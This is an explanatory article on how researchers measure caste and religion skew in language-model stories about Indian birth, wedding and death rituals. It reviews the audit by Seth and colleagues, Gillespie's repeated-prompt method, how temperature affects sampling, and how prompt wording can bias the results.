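# Measuring representational bias in language models' stories about cultural rituals by repeatedly asking for another story

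## Default portrayals and why one story is not enough to measure them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text in response to a request, or prompt. If the prompt asks only for a 500-word story about a wedding in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, the model has to supply the other details. It has to name the couple, and in northern India a name often points to a religion. It also has to choose who conducts the ceremony, perhaps a priest chanting from the Vedas or a qazi with a marriage contract. The families have some level of wealth, and they belong to some caste even if the story doesn't mention it. The couple will be a man and a woman unless the text says otherwise.

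GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, received a prompt of this kind about a birth ritual in the same state. It wrote about a baby called Aarav in the holy city of Varanasi, who sits on his grandmother's lap for his Annaprasana, a Hindu ceremony for a child's first solid food, while his grandfather reads from the Vedas. The prompt did not mention Varanasi or Hinduism. The story comes from *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 7,200 stories about rituals in four Indian states.

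A model's default portrayal is the set of identities it supplies when the prompt leaves them open. An unmarked prompt is one that does not name the identity under study. The term "unmarked" comes from linguistics. As Gillespie points out in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, people specify a "gay wedding" but not a "straight wedding" because "wedding" alone already refers to the version with more social status.

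The story about Aarav is hardly evidence of bias, since most people in Uttar Pradesh are Hindu and a story has to be about someone. The proportion of such stories among many could be biased, but measuring it takes more than one story.

### Representational bias and the harms it covers

Representational bias is a systematic skew in the groups a system portrays and in how it portrays them. Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2017 keynote by the AI researcher Kate Crawford. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reported that Crawford distinguished allocative harm from representational harm. A bank's software that keeps refusing mortgages to women does allocative harm, because it withholds a resource. A system does representational harm when its depiction of a group reinforces that group's subordination, even if nobody loses a loan or a job.

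Crawford sorted representational harms into four kinds. In the summary by Seth and colleagues, stereotyping attaches the same traits to all members of a group, and denigration uses historically demeaning terms to belittle them. Non-recognition is a failure to acknowledge that a group exists. Under-representation limits a group's visibility so much that its identity disappears. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) also follows Crawford but defines the recognition harm as inaccuracy in recognition tasks, such as a speech system that makes more mistakes with some voices. For stories, the useful sense is the failure to acknowledge a group.

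Counting who appears in a set of stories mainly measures non-recognition and under-representation. It measures stereotyping and denigration poorly, since a group can appear often and still be portrayed badly. It therefore complements older work, much of which looked at stereotypes. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, found stereotyping among the motivations of 50 papers and among the techniques of 58. According to Liu, Goel and colleagues in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), interest in measuring erasure, the removal of a group or its distinctiveness from view, is more recent.

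*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) distinguishes two forms of absence, in which a group either never appears or appears with the symbols of a dominant group. A set of wedding stories with no tribal couples would be an example of the first. A story that gives a tribal couple a standard Hindu ceremony would be an example of the second, because it names the group but leaves out its customs. A simple tally of labels would count that story as a gain in diversity.

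Liu and colleagues define erasure as giving something less emphasis in a text than it would receive in a better alternative, meaning one that does less to reproduce an unjust social or historical pattern. Sometimes a single text is enough to show erasure. Their example is a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting," when the better alternative would have stated that police officers shot and killed him. But no particular sentence in Aarav's story should have been about a Muslim family, so the better alternative to a ritual story is a better *set* of stories. This is one reason researchers tend to treat erasure as a pattern across many outputs.

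A tally also gives evidence of who appears in the stories, but it can't settle whether the portrayals are just. Engelmann and Susser argue that even an accurate depiction can help keep a harmful hierarchy in place, so stories that matched the population perfectly could still do damage. Someone has to read the stories to judge whether the people in them come across as equals.

### Why the same prompt gives different stories

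A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which only four tokens can follow "So long and thanks for," and the model assigns 0.44 to "all," 0.33 to "the," 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that." The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text, the model computes new probabilities based on the longer text, and the process repeats.

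The religion in a story results from many small random draws as the model generates text, not from a separate step, and each draw changes the probabilities for the next. Once "Varanasi" appears, a mention of the Vedas becomes more likely. A different early draw can change the whole story, which is why two runs of the same prompt may share a plot but portray different families.

A setting called temperature controls how loaded the die is. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *u*ᵢ, and the software divides the scores by the temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

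*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

With the raw scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, the example from Jurafsky and Martin comes out as follows.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favor whatever was already ahead: "all" leads "the" by 11 points at temperature 1 and by 90 points at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the top token every time, and in principle the same prompt then always yields the same text. (In practice small differences can remain even at zero, as Anthropic's *Glossary* warns.)

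So a default portrayal depends on both the model and its settings. A researcher who lowered the temperature could make a mild preference look like a near-total one. Seth and colleagues kept the temperature at its default of 1. Some newer models restrict this setting. A request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and a developer forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message indicating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the value 1.

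The text already in front of the model also shapes a story. The context window is the amount of text a model can draw on while it writes. Anthropic compares it to working memory, as distinct from the model's training data. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that in a conversation, each message and reply stays in the window and becomes part of the input for the next reply. A researcher can therefore choose what text the window contains. Sending the same prompt a hundred times, each time with a fresh window, gives a hundred independent requests. A history prompt includes the earlier stories and asks for one more.

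Context length is no longer much of an obstacle to requesting many stories in one conversation. By Anthropic's rule of thumb of 3.5 characters per token, a 500-word story takes about 850 tokens, so a hundred stories fill less than a tenth of the million-token context windows on current Claude models.

Independent requests also make the arithmetic simple. Muslims are about 14 percent of India's population. If a model gave them exactly that share of its stories, a single story would leave them out 86 percent of the time, so one story without them tells a researcher almost nothing. Ten stories would all leave them out 22 percent of the time (0.86 to the tenth power), which is still no cause for suspicion. For a hundred stories, the chance falls to about three in ten million, so a researcher who found no Muslim family in any of them could rule out the 14 percent share.

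### What a model usually writes and what it can write

People who argue about bias in generated stories are often talking about different things. One is what the model usually writes, which can be measured with independent requests that use an unmarked prompt. Another is what it writes when asked for variety without being told what kind, for instance when it is shown the earlier stories and asked for a different one. A third is what it can write on exact instructions, such as a prompt for a story about a Muslim wedding in Rajasthan.

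Success on exact instructions is weak evidence about the other two. A model may write a competent story about a Muslim wedding when asked and still never write one unasked. But if it can write the story, a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why it usually doesn't.

Seth and colleagues argue that minoritized groups should appear in stories without users having to ask for them, though they accept that direct prompts can ensure inclusion. Their argument seems right for at least one common case. A teacher who asks for twenty stories about Indian weddings, with no particular families in mind, gets the default every time and has no reason to notice who is missing. Asking for a particular kind of wedding is a better solution for a novelist who already knows who the characters are.

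Requests for variety matter because they fall between these cases. If asking for "a different story" brings in other religions and castes, the skew is shallow, and a user can shift it without knowing what to ask for. A skew that survives such requests is more serious. The degree to which it survives them is its persistence, which Seth and colleagues call "stickiness."

### Caste, religion and the choice of rituals

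Caste is a hereditary and hierarchical division of society, traditionally tied to occupation. It began in Hinduism, but many Indians of other religions have a caste too. The broadest scheme has four *varnas*: Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra. In daily life, people mostly deal with much smaller units called *jatis*, the castes and subcastes, of which India has more than 3,000.

For affirmative action, the Indian government sorts citizens in yet another way, and this is the scheme that makes counting practical. Seth and colleagues describe the groups roughly as follows:

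- Scheduled Castes (SC) are the Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable, along with some Shudra communities.
- Scheduled Tribes (ST) are tribal communities outside the caste system.
- Other Backward Classes (OBC), an official term, are castes in the middle of the hierarchy that remain marginalized.
- General castes are everyone else, and they include the socially dominant castes.

A story about the Dhobi, a caste of washermen in Uttar Pradesh, is thus counted as SC, because the state's official list puts the Dhobi there. A story about a Rajput family in Rajasthan counts as General. Four groups are far easier to compare with official figures than 3,000 *jatis*, but a hundred stories about Brahmins and a hundred about many different General castes give the same tally. The national figures are also inconsistent. Seth and colleagues give 25 percent for SC, 9 for ST and 35 for OBC,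 a total of 69 percent, but elsewhere in the same paper the total is 64 percent.

Births, weddings and funerals suit the audit because religion and caste are harder to leave out of stories about them than out of a story about a delayed train. Vedic chants or an *aarti*, a rite of reverence with lamps, mark a family as Hindu, and a mosque points to a Muslim one. Funerals have their own signs, such as the immersion of ashes in the Ganges. The three rituals exist nearly everywhere, but in India they have kept especially strong ties to both religion and caste. Models tend to indicate religion without being asked but mention caste less readily, so half of the audit's prompts asked for the participants' caste where relevant.

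A drawback of focusing on rituals is that tradition influences them most, so a default portrayal found in wedding stories may not hold for stories about offices or schools.

### From fill-in-the-blank tests to stories

Most earlier tests of bias in language models used templates. A researcher writes a sentence with a gap, such as "___ is intelligent," and checks whether the model is more likely to fill it with a name more common among men or women, or in one ethnic group. Templates are easy to use and scale to thousands of sentences, and a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can measure this tendency without sampling.

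Scores from template tests are hard to interpret. Seth and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a template's structure led to drastically different conclusions. Template sentences are also much simpler than ordinary prose, and they contain only the associations that a researcher thought to write down. Schwöbel and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name and compared the result with the country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues question what a low score on this test means. If Pakistan scores too low, the test does not show whether the model has erased Pakistan or Pakistan's English speakers.

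Templates are poorly suited to measuring absence because a sentence with a gap for the bride's caste already mentions caste. A story can leave caste out, or give the bride a caste and the servants none, and these omissions are part of what researchers want to find. Stories also show how identities are combined, such as whether the only poor family is also the only tribal one, and they are closer to what people ask chatbots for. But stories are slow to analyze because someone has to read them, and Seth and colleagues coded all 7,200 by hand.

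## The audit of 7,200 stories about Indian rituals

Seth and colleagues published their audit in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. They wanted to know how closely the religions and castes in GPT-4 Turbo's stories match the population of the Indian states where they are set, and whether asking for variety improves the match.

Seth and colleagues started from Gillespie's method of making independent requests for the same story and counting the identities in the answers. Gillespie's prompts dealt with subjects such as marital conflict and workplace discrimination, and the analysis was mainly about gender and sexuality. They applied the method to religion and caste, compared the counts with official population figures, and added history prompts.

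### How the researchers asked for stories

Every prompt starts with "Tell me a 500-word story about a" and then names a birth, wedding or death ritual and a state. The states are Uttar Pradesh in the north, Tamil Nadu in the south, Odisha in the east and Rajasthan in the west.

The baseline prompt ends there, and the researchers sent it as 100 independent requests for each ritual in each state. The two history prompts continue with "Here are the stories you generated previously," followed by the stories themselves. The implicit diversity prompt ends with "Please give me another story," and the explicit diversity prompt with "Please give me a different story." The two are more alike than one might expect from their names, since even the explicit prompt doesn't specify what should be different.

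Half of the prompts also include the phrase "mentioning the caste of the main participants, if and where relevant." Seth and colleagues coded caste only in the stories from these prompts, and religion only in the stories from the prompts without the phrase. The caste results are also narrower than the religion results, because they show which castes GPT-4 Turbo picks when the prompt mentions caste, but not how often it would bring up caste on its own.

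The audit covers 72 combinations of two kinds of prompt (with and without the caste phrase), three rituals, four states and three ways of asking. At 100 stories per combination, the total is 7,200, half about religion and half about caste. Only a third of the stories come from independent requests, and the model wrote the other 4,800 in response to history prompts.

The researchers left the model's settings at their defaults, including a temperature of 1 and a frequency penalty of zero. A higher frequency penalty makes a model less likely to reuse words, which could have introduced some variety unrelated to the prompts.

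Seth and colleagues also considered more explicit wordings, listed in an appendix to the preprint. One asked for "another story with another religion as the backdrop." They rejected it because a model trained to follow instructions would comply, which would reveal little about its own tendencies. Another gave the model a list of the ritual's name, religion and caste and asked it to vary one or more of them. Earlier research had found that the order of such a list affects which item a model attends to most, and the team could not have coded enough stories by hand to try every order.

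The history prompts are deliberately vague, so a model can follow them without varying the family's caste. A second story about a Brahmin family, with a new baby and a new village, is still a different story.

The researchers read every story and noted the religious signs or caste names in it. They then used official lists to sort the castes into the four administrative groups (General, OBC, SC and ST), and found that the model had invented some of the castes. About 8 percent of the stories didn't clearly belong to one religion, and the researchers generally left those out.

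They compared the stories with a benchmark distribution, the groups' shares of each state's population. They attribute the caste shares to India's 2011 census. But *Importance of Caste-Based Headcounts* reports that India last counted its whole population by caste in 1931, so the OBC shares are probably less reliable than that attribution suggests.

### Castes in the baseline stories

The table shows the percentage of stories about General castes next to the group's share of each state's population.

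| Ritual | State | Population | Baseline | Implicit ("another") | Explicit ("different") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Rajasthan | 27 | 70 | 16 | 27 |
| Birth | Odisha | 15 | 50 | 11 | 27 |
| Birth | Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52 | 12 | 27 |
| Birth | Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 |
| Wedding | Rajasthan | 27 | 78 | 23 | 24 |
| Wedding | Odisha | 15 | 51 | 15 | 18 |
| Wedding | Tamil Nadu | 5 | 54 | 29 | 30 |
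| Wedding | Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 84 | 39 | 42 |
| Death | Rajasthan | 27 | 78 | 7 | 12 |
| Death | Odisha | 15 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Death | Tamil Nadu | 5 | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| Death | Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 77 | 23 | 23 |

With the baseline prompt, General castes exceed their population share in all twelve rows of the table, and each difference is statistically significant by the test Seth and colleagues used. On average, General castes appear in 61 percent of the baseline stories but make up 17 percent of the population. For death stories, the excess ranges from 23 percentage points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. The largest gap, 64 points, is for weddings in Uttar Pradesh. The relative excess is especially large in Tamil Nadu, where General castes are a twentieth of the population but appear in half of the birth and wedding stories.

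A few of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the text, the excess in birth stories is 54 points for Uttar Pradesh and 34 for Odisha, but the charts show 56 and 35. The population shares in the Uttar Pradesh chart also add up to only 91 percent. General castes are by definition everyone outside the other three groups, so their share should be 29 percent if the other shares are right. That would reduce the excess in the state's birth stories to 47 points, which is still very large.

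The OBC group is the largest in each of the four states, but its share of the stories is below its share of the population in every baseline set. It makes up half of Uttar Pradesh's population but only a tenth of the state's wedding stories. Scheduled Castes fare worse, with no baseline wedding stories in Rajasthan, where they are 18 percent of the population. Their share of baseline stories exceeds their share of the population only for death stories in Odisha, where they account for 23 percent of the stories and 17 percent of the population.

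The castes especially typical of the baseline death stories were Rajputs in Rajasthan, Brahmins in Uttar Pradesh, Khandayats in Odisha, and Chettiars and Vellalars in Tamil Nadu. Words such as "respected" and "revered" were also more common in these stories than in the ones from the history prompts. In the baseline wedding stories, the central words included "opulent," "regal" and "grandeur," so the default wedding looks rich as well as upper-caste, although the researchers didn't count wealth separately.

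### How the castes changed when the model saw its earlier stories

The history prompts had a large effect on caste, even though neither specified which castes to include. The average share of General castes fell from 61 percent with the baseline prompt to 22 percent with the implicit prompt and 26 percent with the explicit one. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, the absolute distance from the population share is also useful. It averaged 45 percentage points for the baseline prompt, 13 for the implicit prompt and 14 for the explicit one.

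But the results varied widely between states and rituals. Birth stories in Rajasthan with the explicit prompt matched population shares most closely. General castes received 27 percent of the stories (against 27 percent of the population), OBC 40 percent (42), SC 18 percent (18) and ST 16 percent (13). The implicit prompt overshot in the same state, reducing General castes to 16 percent. For death stories in Rajasthan, both history prompts overshot, reducing the General share from 78 percent to 7 and 12 percent.

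The corrections could be erratic. In Odisha, where Scheduled Tribes are 22 percent of the population, the explicit prompt put them in 4 percent of wedding stories, 8 percent of birth stories and 70 percent of death stories. Requests for a different story apparently led to tribal communities often for funerals but hardly ever for weddings.

In the Tamil Nadu stories, General castes became much less overrepresented, but the share they lost went mostly to OBC families, and Scheduled Castes gained little. Scheduled Castes are 24 percent of the state's people, but their share of the stories never rose above 11 percent for any ritual or prompt. For weddings, it was 2 percent with both the baseline and the explicit prompt. Tracking only the dominant group would have shown a clear improvement in the wedding stories, even though Scheduled Castes were still almost absent.

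Uttar Pradesh had the most persistent skew in birth stories, where the General share fell from 76 percent to 73 with the implicit prompt and 65 with the explicit one. The share fell further in wedding stories, from 84 percent to about 40, and in death stories, from 77 percent to 23 with both prompts. Seth and colleagues write that General castes remained over-represented in these death stories, but in their chart the population share is 20 percent and the difference isn't marked as significant. Because the skew mostly persisted for births and nearly vanished for deaths, with the same model, state and wording, it is hard to describe the persistence of caste bias in GPT-4 Turbo with a single number.

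The explicit prompt did not work better than the implicit one, even though "different" is a stronger word than "another." In nine of the twelve rows, the explicit prompt gave a higher General share. For weddings the differences are only 1 to 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 stories per prompt, but for births in Rajasthan, Odisha and Tamil Nadu they are 11 to 16 points.

The content of the wedding stories changed along with the castes. Stories from the history prompts contained more words like "acceptance," "barriers" and "inter-caste," and many were about couples who overcome their families' norms. In stories from all three prompts, marriages between caste groups were far more common than in Indian marriage statistics. The later stories also named more specific ceremonies and objects, such as the *pheras*, the circuits a Hindu couple makes around the sacred fire.

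### Religion

Religion was much harder to shift. In Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh, the Hindu share of the stories exceeds the Hindu share of the population for every ritual and every prompt. In 18 of these 27 sets of stories, the Hindu share is exactly 100 percent. The lowest share is 91 percent, for death stories in Rajasthan with the implicit prompt. Hindus are 88 percent of that state's population.

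Muslims are nearly missing from the audit's stories. Adding up the percentages in the charts gives roughly 23 stories about Muslims among the 3,600 coded for religion. If each state's stories had matched the religious makeup of its population, there would have been about 324. About 20 of the 23 came from the implicit prompt, two from the baseline prompt and one from the explicit prompt, so asking for "another" story helped very slightly and asking for "a different" one didn't help.

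Weddings are the most extreme case. The charts show no Muslim weddings among 1,200 wedding stories, including 300 set in Uttar Pradesh, where Muslims are 19 percent of the population.

Odisha is the exception to the Hindu predominance, but Muslims are absent there too, appearing in none of its 900 stories. The history prompts there increased the share of "Other," which covers Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists, Jains and tribal religions and makes up 4 percent of Odisha's population in the benchmark.

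| Ritual in Odisha | Baseline "Other" | Implicit "Other" | Explicit "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0 | 21 | 15 |
| Wedding | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Death | 17 | 54 | 97 |

Seth and colleagues write that the baseline prompt significantly over-represented Hindus in all four states for all three rituals. Their chart contradicts this for Odisha, which is 94 percent Hindu. Under the baseline prompt, 83 percent of the state's death stories are Hindu, and the 3-point excess of Hindu wedding stories is not significant.

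With the explicit prompt, only 3 percent of the death stories in Odisha were Hindu. The stories were hardly more diverse, because the prompt replaced a mostly Hindu set with one that was almost entirely "Other." The separate stories coded for caste show a similar jump, with Scheduled Tribes at 70 percent for the same ritual and prompt. Because the shift appears in both sets, it's unlikely to be an accident of coding.

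Many of the "Other" stories describe "a tribal ritual", or something close to it, without naming the tribe. The baseline death stories from Odisha used the vocabulary of Hindu funerals, such as cremation, ashes, the Ganges and *moksha* (release from the cycle of rebirth). The later ones turned to music and dance and presented death as a natural event to celebrate. Seth and colleagues consider this stereotyping and flattening, and note that Odisha's stories also contained the most invented castes and rituals. Counting only the category "Other" doesn't separate such stories from those about a real community's customs.

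Seth and colleagues suggest that this happened in Odisha because 22 percent of its population is tribal, the largest share of the four states, but they add that the question needs more research. Rajasthan complicates this explanation. Its population is 13 percent tribal, and with the history prompts about a quarter of its death stories coded for caste were about Scheduled Tribes. Yet "Other" religions made up at most 1 percent of its death stories coded for religion. The model could evidently include tribal people in its Rajasthan stories, but it did so only after a prompt had mentioned caste.

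The categories also don't match. If 22 percent of Odisha's people belong to Scheduled Tribes and only 4 percent have an "Other" religion, then most tribal people must count as Hindu or Muslim in the religion figures. A story about a tribal funeral may fall under "Other" even though the benchmark would count the same family as Hindu. That could explain some of the apparent excess of "Other," but hardly a jump to 97 percent.

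Religion varied less than caste when the model was asked for another story, and there are at least two possible explanations. The model's preference for Hindu stories may be stronger than its preference for General castes. The difference may also be partly due to the prompts, because those used for the caste results mention caste, which may hint that a new story could change it, while those used for the religion results don't mention religion in this way. Separating these explanations would require adding a phrase that asks for the participants' religion "if and where relevant" and checking whether religion then varied as much as caste did.

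Every couple in the wedding stories was heterosexual, whichever prompt the researchers used. In the death stories, across states and prompts, "the eldest son" was often responsible for completing the ritual, and female relatives were largely missing. These observations come from an analysis of the stories' vocabulary and themes, and the researchers didn't set out to measure gender or sexuality.

### How Seth and colleagues interpret the results

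Seth and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo severely under-represents minoritized castes and religions. They consider the bias more deeply embedded than earlier work had shown, because asking for variety changed the mix of castes only partially and inconsistently, and changed the mix of religions little. They think small changes to a prompt can't eliminate the bias in current models.

Seth and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that the model has a "winner-takes-all" tendency, in which even a small statistical advantage for one group in the training data leads it to exclude other groups almost entirely from its output. Their main evidence is that Muslims are absent from the stories even though sources that developers commonly use for training contain plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims. If they are right, adding more diverse training data may not be enough, and developers would also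 have to change how models turn data into text. The body of the paper presents this as a conjecture, saying that the bias "may exhibit" such a dynamic, and the abstract is only slightly less cautious.

The published paper and the preprint report the same results, but some of the wording differs. According to the preprint, the history prompts change the caste distribution for birth stories, "in some cases eliminating bias," while the published version claims only that they "mitigate" it in some cases. The preprint's wording better fits the explicit prompt's result for births in Rajasthan. The published version links to a public repository for the data and codebook, which the preprint described as forthcoming. It omits the appendices, so readers who want the rejected prompts or examples of coded stories need the preprint.

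The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested only one model. They expect similar results from models trained on similar data, but this study provides no evidence for that. They wrote all the prompts in English because of the team's own language limits, and a request in Hindi or Tamil might produce different families. Their prompts may also differ from what people usually type. Presumably few users paste a list of old stories into a request for a new one, although a long conversation gives the model much the same material.

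They also admit some of their codings may be wrong, because even government records document minority castes and religious groups poorly. They expect such errors to be too few to change the main findings. All six authors belong to the General category, and five grew up in India. They disclose this because they lack the lived experience of people from minoritized castes, which may have influenced their analysis.

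GPT-4 Turbo is also a closed model that its developer can change without notice, so the results describe the model as it was when the researchers collected the stories. Repeating the audit has since become harder. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, set GPT-4 Turbo's shutdown for October 23, 2026, after the company had shut down the last preview versions in March. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown. Other researchers can still recode the existing stories, but they will probably have to use a different model to collect new ones. If their results differ, the cause could just as easily be the change of model as a flaw in the original study.

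## Wording the request and sampling the default

Anyone repeating the audit on a current model has to decide how to word the request, how many times to send it and which settings to record. Gillespie, whose method the audit extends, made the same decisions in 2023 with an earlier generation of chatbots.

### Gillespie's five prompts

Gillespie wrote five prompts, each specific enough to produce a recognizable kind of story but open enough to fit many identities. He sent each prompt 50 times to each of four tools: ChatGPT, Google Bard (now Gemini), and Microsoft's Bing AI in its "balanced" and "creative" modes, counted separately. He refreshed the tool before each request so that it wouldn't treat the requests as one conversation. The 1,000 requests yielded 954 usable responses, which he and his assistants coded by hand.

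| Request | Left open | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people fall in love and live happily ever after | The couple's genders | 198 | 1 definitely queer couple |
| A couple's parents object to their marriage at a holiday gathering | The couple's genders, the holiday | 200 | 1 definitely queer couple; Thanksgiving in 139 of the 154 responses that named a holiday |
| Someone faces discrimination at work, then cooks a favorite meal | The person's gender, the kind of discrimination | 200 | A female main character in 195 |
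| A white man and a black man argue in public and the police arrive | Who is to blame, how the police behave | 159 | Reasonable police in 123 |
| Riley, bullied in high school, finds help | Riley's gender | 197 | "They" for Riley in 90 |

In 177 of the love stories, one character had masculine pronouns and the other feminine ones. Another 20 left out at least one character's pronouns but had the same plots and similar first names, so Gillespie coded them as "presumably straight." The second set had one queer couple, the only couple whose parents objected to their sexuality.

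The other named holidays were Christmas (12 responses), the Fourth of July (2) and Easter (1). The stories about discrimination dealt mostly with gender and race, and none mentioned caste. Gillespie suggests that the tools' training data may overrepresent American and European text, or that the tools may have responded to his location or his use of English.

Most of the missing responses came from the prompt about the two men, the only one of the five that specified race. Bing's creative mode answered it 14 times out of 50. According to Gillespie's notes, 22 of the 36 refusals said it couldn't write a news article about a hypothetical event, and only 10 mentioned offense or racial tension. This contradicts his statement that the refusals mostly cited racially charged topics or offense.

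Gillespie declined to present his counts as statistics because another 200 requests might have given different numbers. A margin of error can express that uncertainty, which applies to any sample, but his description of the study contains better reasons for caution. The tools required him to sign in, so he couldn't rule out personalization, and Bing sometimes searched the web and used the results in its stories. The totals also combine four tools with different underlying models, so one queer couple in 198 stories isn't an estimate of any single model's rate. He kept the set small so that people could read all of it, and used the counts to separate what was nearly universal from what was nearly absent.

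### Leaving the identity open

The basic rule is to use an unmarked prompt, one that leaves the trait being studied unspecified. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of age in generated stories, found that young protagonists dominated and middle-aged ones were scarce when the prompt left age open. Asking only for stories about older adults could not have revealed this, because the prompt would have set the characters' ages.

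Leaving an identity out of a request is hard because other words can hint at it. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. With no gender given, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Starting the story with "her partner" changed little, but "his partner" led to more same-sex couples. Even after "his," the model sometimes wrote the story so that the nurse was a woman.

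Prompt details with no obvious connection to the identity being studied can also affect the measured bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) covers about 150,000 children's stories from five models. Adding stereotypical character traits to the prompt reduced the gender skew compared with neutral prompts, whichever gender the traits were associated with. So a researcher who adds a kind grandmother or an ambitious student to make the request more natural may change the bias they are trying to measure.

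A word in the prompt can greatly change the stories even if it doesn't describe a person. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for a "potential" Norwegian story, for example, making 50 requests for each of 236 countries. They included "potential" because in early tests without it, the model often summarized existing novels. When they later tried leaving it out, the model usually wrote in each country's language instead of English.

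In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) used a prompt in which an animal says "I must go to the river," or to a farm, kitchen or store, and the model continues the story from the animal's arrival. Because the animal speaks in the first person, the prompt needs no third-person pronoun for it. Of 23,800 stories from six models, 40.6 percent used masculine pronouns for the animal and 2.2 percent used feminine ones. The rest used neutral pronouns, mostly "it," or repeated the animal's name.

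Finkley and colleagues counted these neutral stories as a separate result. Without them, the paper could have reported only that about 5 percent of the gendered animals were female, and readers wouldn't have known how often the models left the animal's gender unstated. People who completed a nearly identical story used feminine pronouns in 13.4 percent of all stories, or a quarter of those with a gendered animal.

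The audit's prompts don't mention religion, but several of their features could favor Hindu stories. The word "ritual" suggests priests and sacred texts more than a party or a visit to a registry office. It may also suggest Hinduism more than other religions, if English-language writing about India uses it mostly for Hindu ceremonies. Gillespie similarly says that "holiday" in his own prompt may bring to mind official holidays and so favor Thanksgiving.

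The preposition may matter as well. The audit asks for a ritual "from the state of" Rajasthan, which can mean one typical of Rajasthan, not just one that takes place there. Muslim weddings are common in Rajasthan, but a writer asked for something typical of the state might still pick a Rajput wedding. One of the prompts in *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking about the childhood of a person "born and brought up in Chennai," which places the person somewhere without asking for a local custom.

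Place names also have associations. Rettberg and Wigers found fjords in the Norwegian stories and olive trees in both the Israeli and the Palestinian ones. Uttar Pradesh contains Varanasi, one of the holiest cities in Hinduism, and Lucknow, which has a long history of Muslim culture. A researcher could test how much the state's name affects the stories by asking for stories set in particular cities, or "in India."

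An English prompt is itself a cue, because it may call up text written for foreigners or well-off Indians. For *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a dataset of children's stories in eight languages, native speakers adapted a single prompt template to each language, so that the language could change while the requested characters stayed the same. To test the effect of language on wedding stories, native speakers could adapt an unmarked prompt to Hindi, Tamil and Odia in the same way, although Bhagat and colleagues found more cultural errors in Indian-language stories than in English ones.

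Every wording carries such cues, so a researcher can send several versions of the request, such as "a wedding ritual from Rajasthan," "a wedding in Rajasthan" and "two people in Rajasthan who get married." If Muslim couples are missing from the stories for every version, the phrasing is unlikely to be the cause.

### Asking for caste, and the prompts the audit rejected

The audit's caste prompts, which include the phrase "if and where relevant," measure which castes the model names, but not how often it would name one unasked. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the rate ρ at which an attribute appears in a usable form from the mix *q* of its values among the outputs where it does. A group's visible share of all the stories is ρ times its share of *q*.

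In the audit, General castes averaged 61 percent of the baseline stories from the caste prompts. Suppose the model named a caste in only one in ten ordinary wedding stories, with the same mix of castes. Then about 6 in 100 stories would name a General caste and 90 would not mention caste. Researchers could estimate the true rate from the audit's own data by counting how many stories name a caste among the half that came from prompts without the caste phrase.

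"Where relevant" also makes the output depend on what the model treats as relevant. A model might mention caste when a family is proud of its lineage or a couple faces prejudice, but omit it from stories about ordinary families. The phrase would then affect which kinds of families are counted.

Zheng and colleagues asked six models from 2025 and 2026 to create characters with a given role in a given country. When the prompt didn't ask for religion, none of the outputs in a typical set of 30 explicitly stated the character's religion. The researchers didn't count names or holidays as evidence, which lowers the count. Still, the result helps explain why the audit used rituals, since a ceremony can reveal a family's religion without anyone stating it.

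Asking for several attributes at once can change the answers. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues compared requests for one attribute with requests for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation together. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the resulting mixes of answers for race, religion and sexual orientation differed by 0.009 to 0.449, depending on the model and the attribute. This supports the audit's decision to code religion only in stories whose prompts didn't mention caste.

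Two of the four history prompts that Seth and colleagues rejected specify "another religion" or "another caste" as the backdrop. These would test whether a model follows instructions, since a model that wrote only Hindu stories when not asked for another religion could still get a perfect score. They could still help check ability, because a model that failed them might lack enough information about other communities.

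The other two rejected prompts ask the model to vary "one or more" of the ritual's name, the religion and the caste. A model could comply by changing only the ritual's name, which comes first in the list. The three attributes can be listed in six orders, so testing each order with 100 stories would have taken six times the work.

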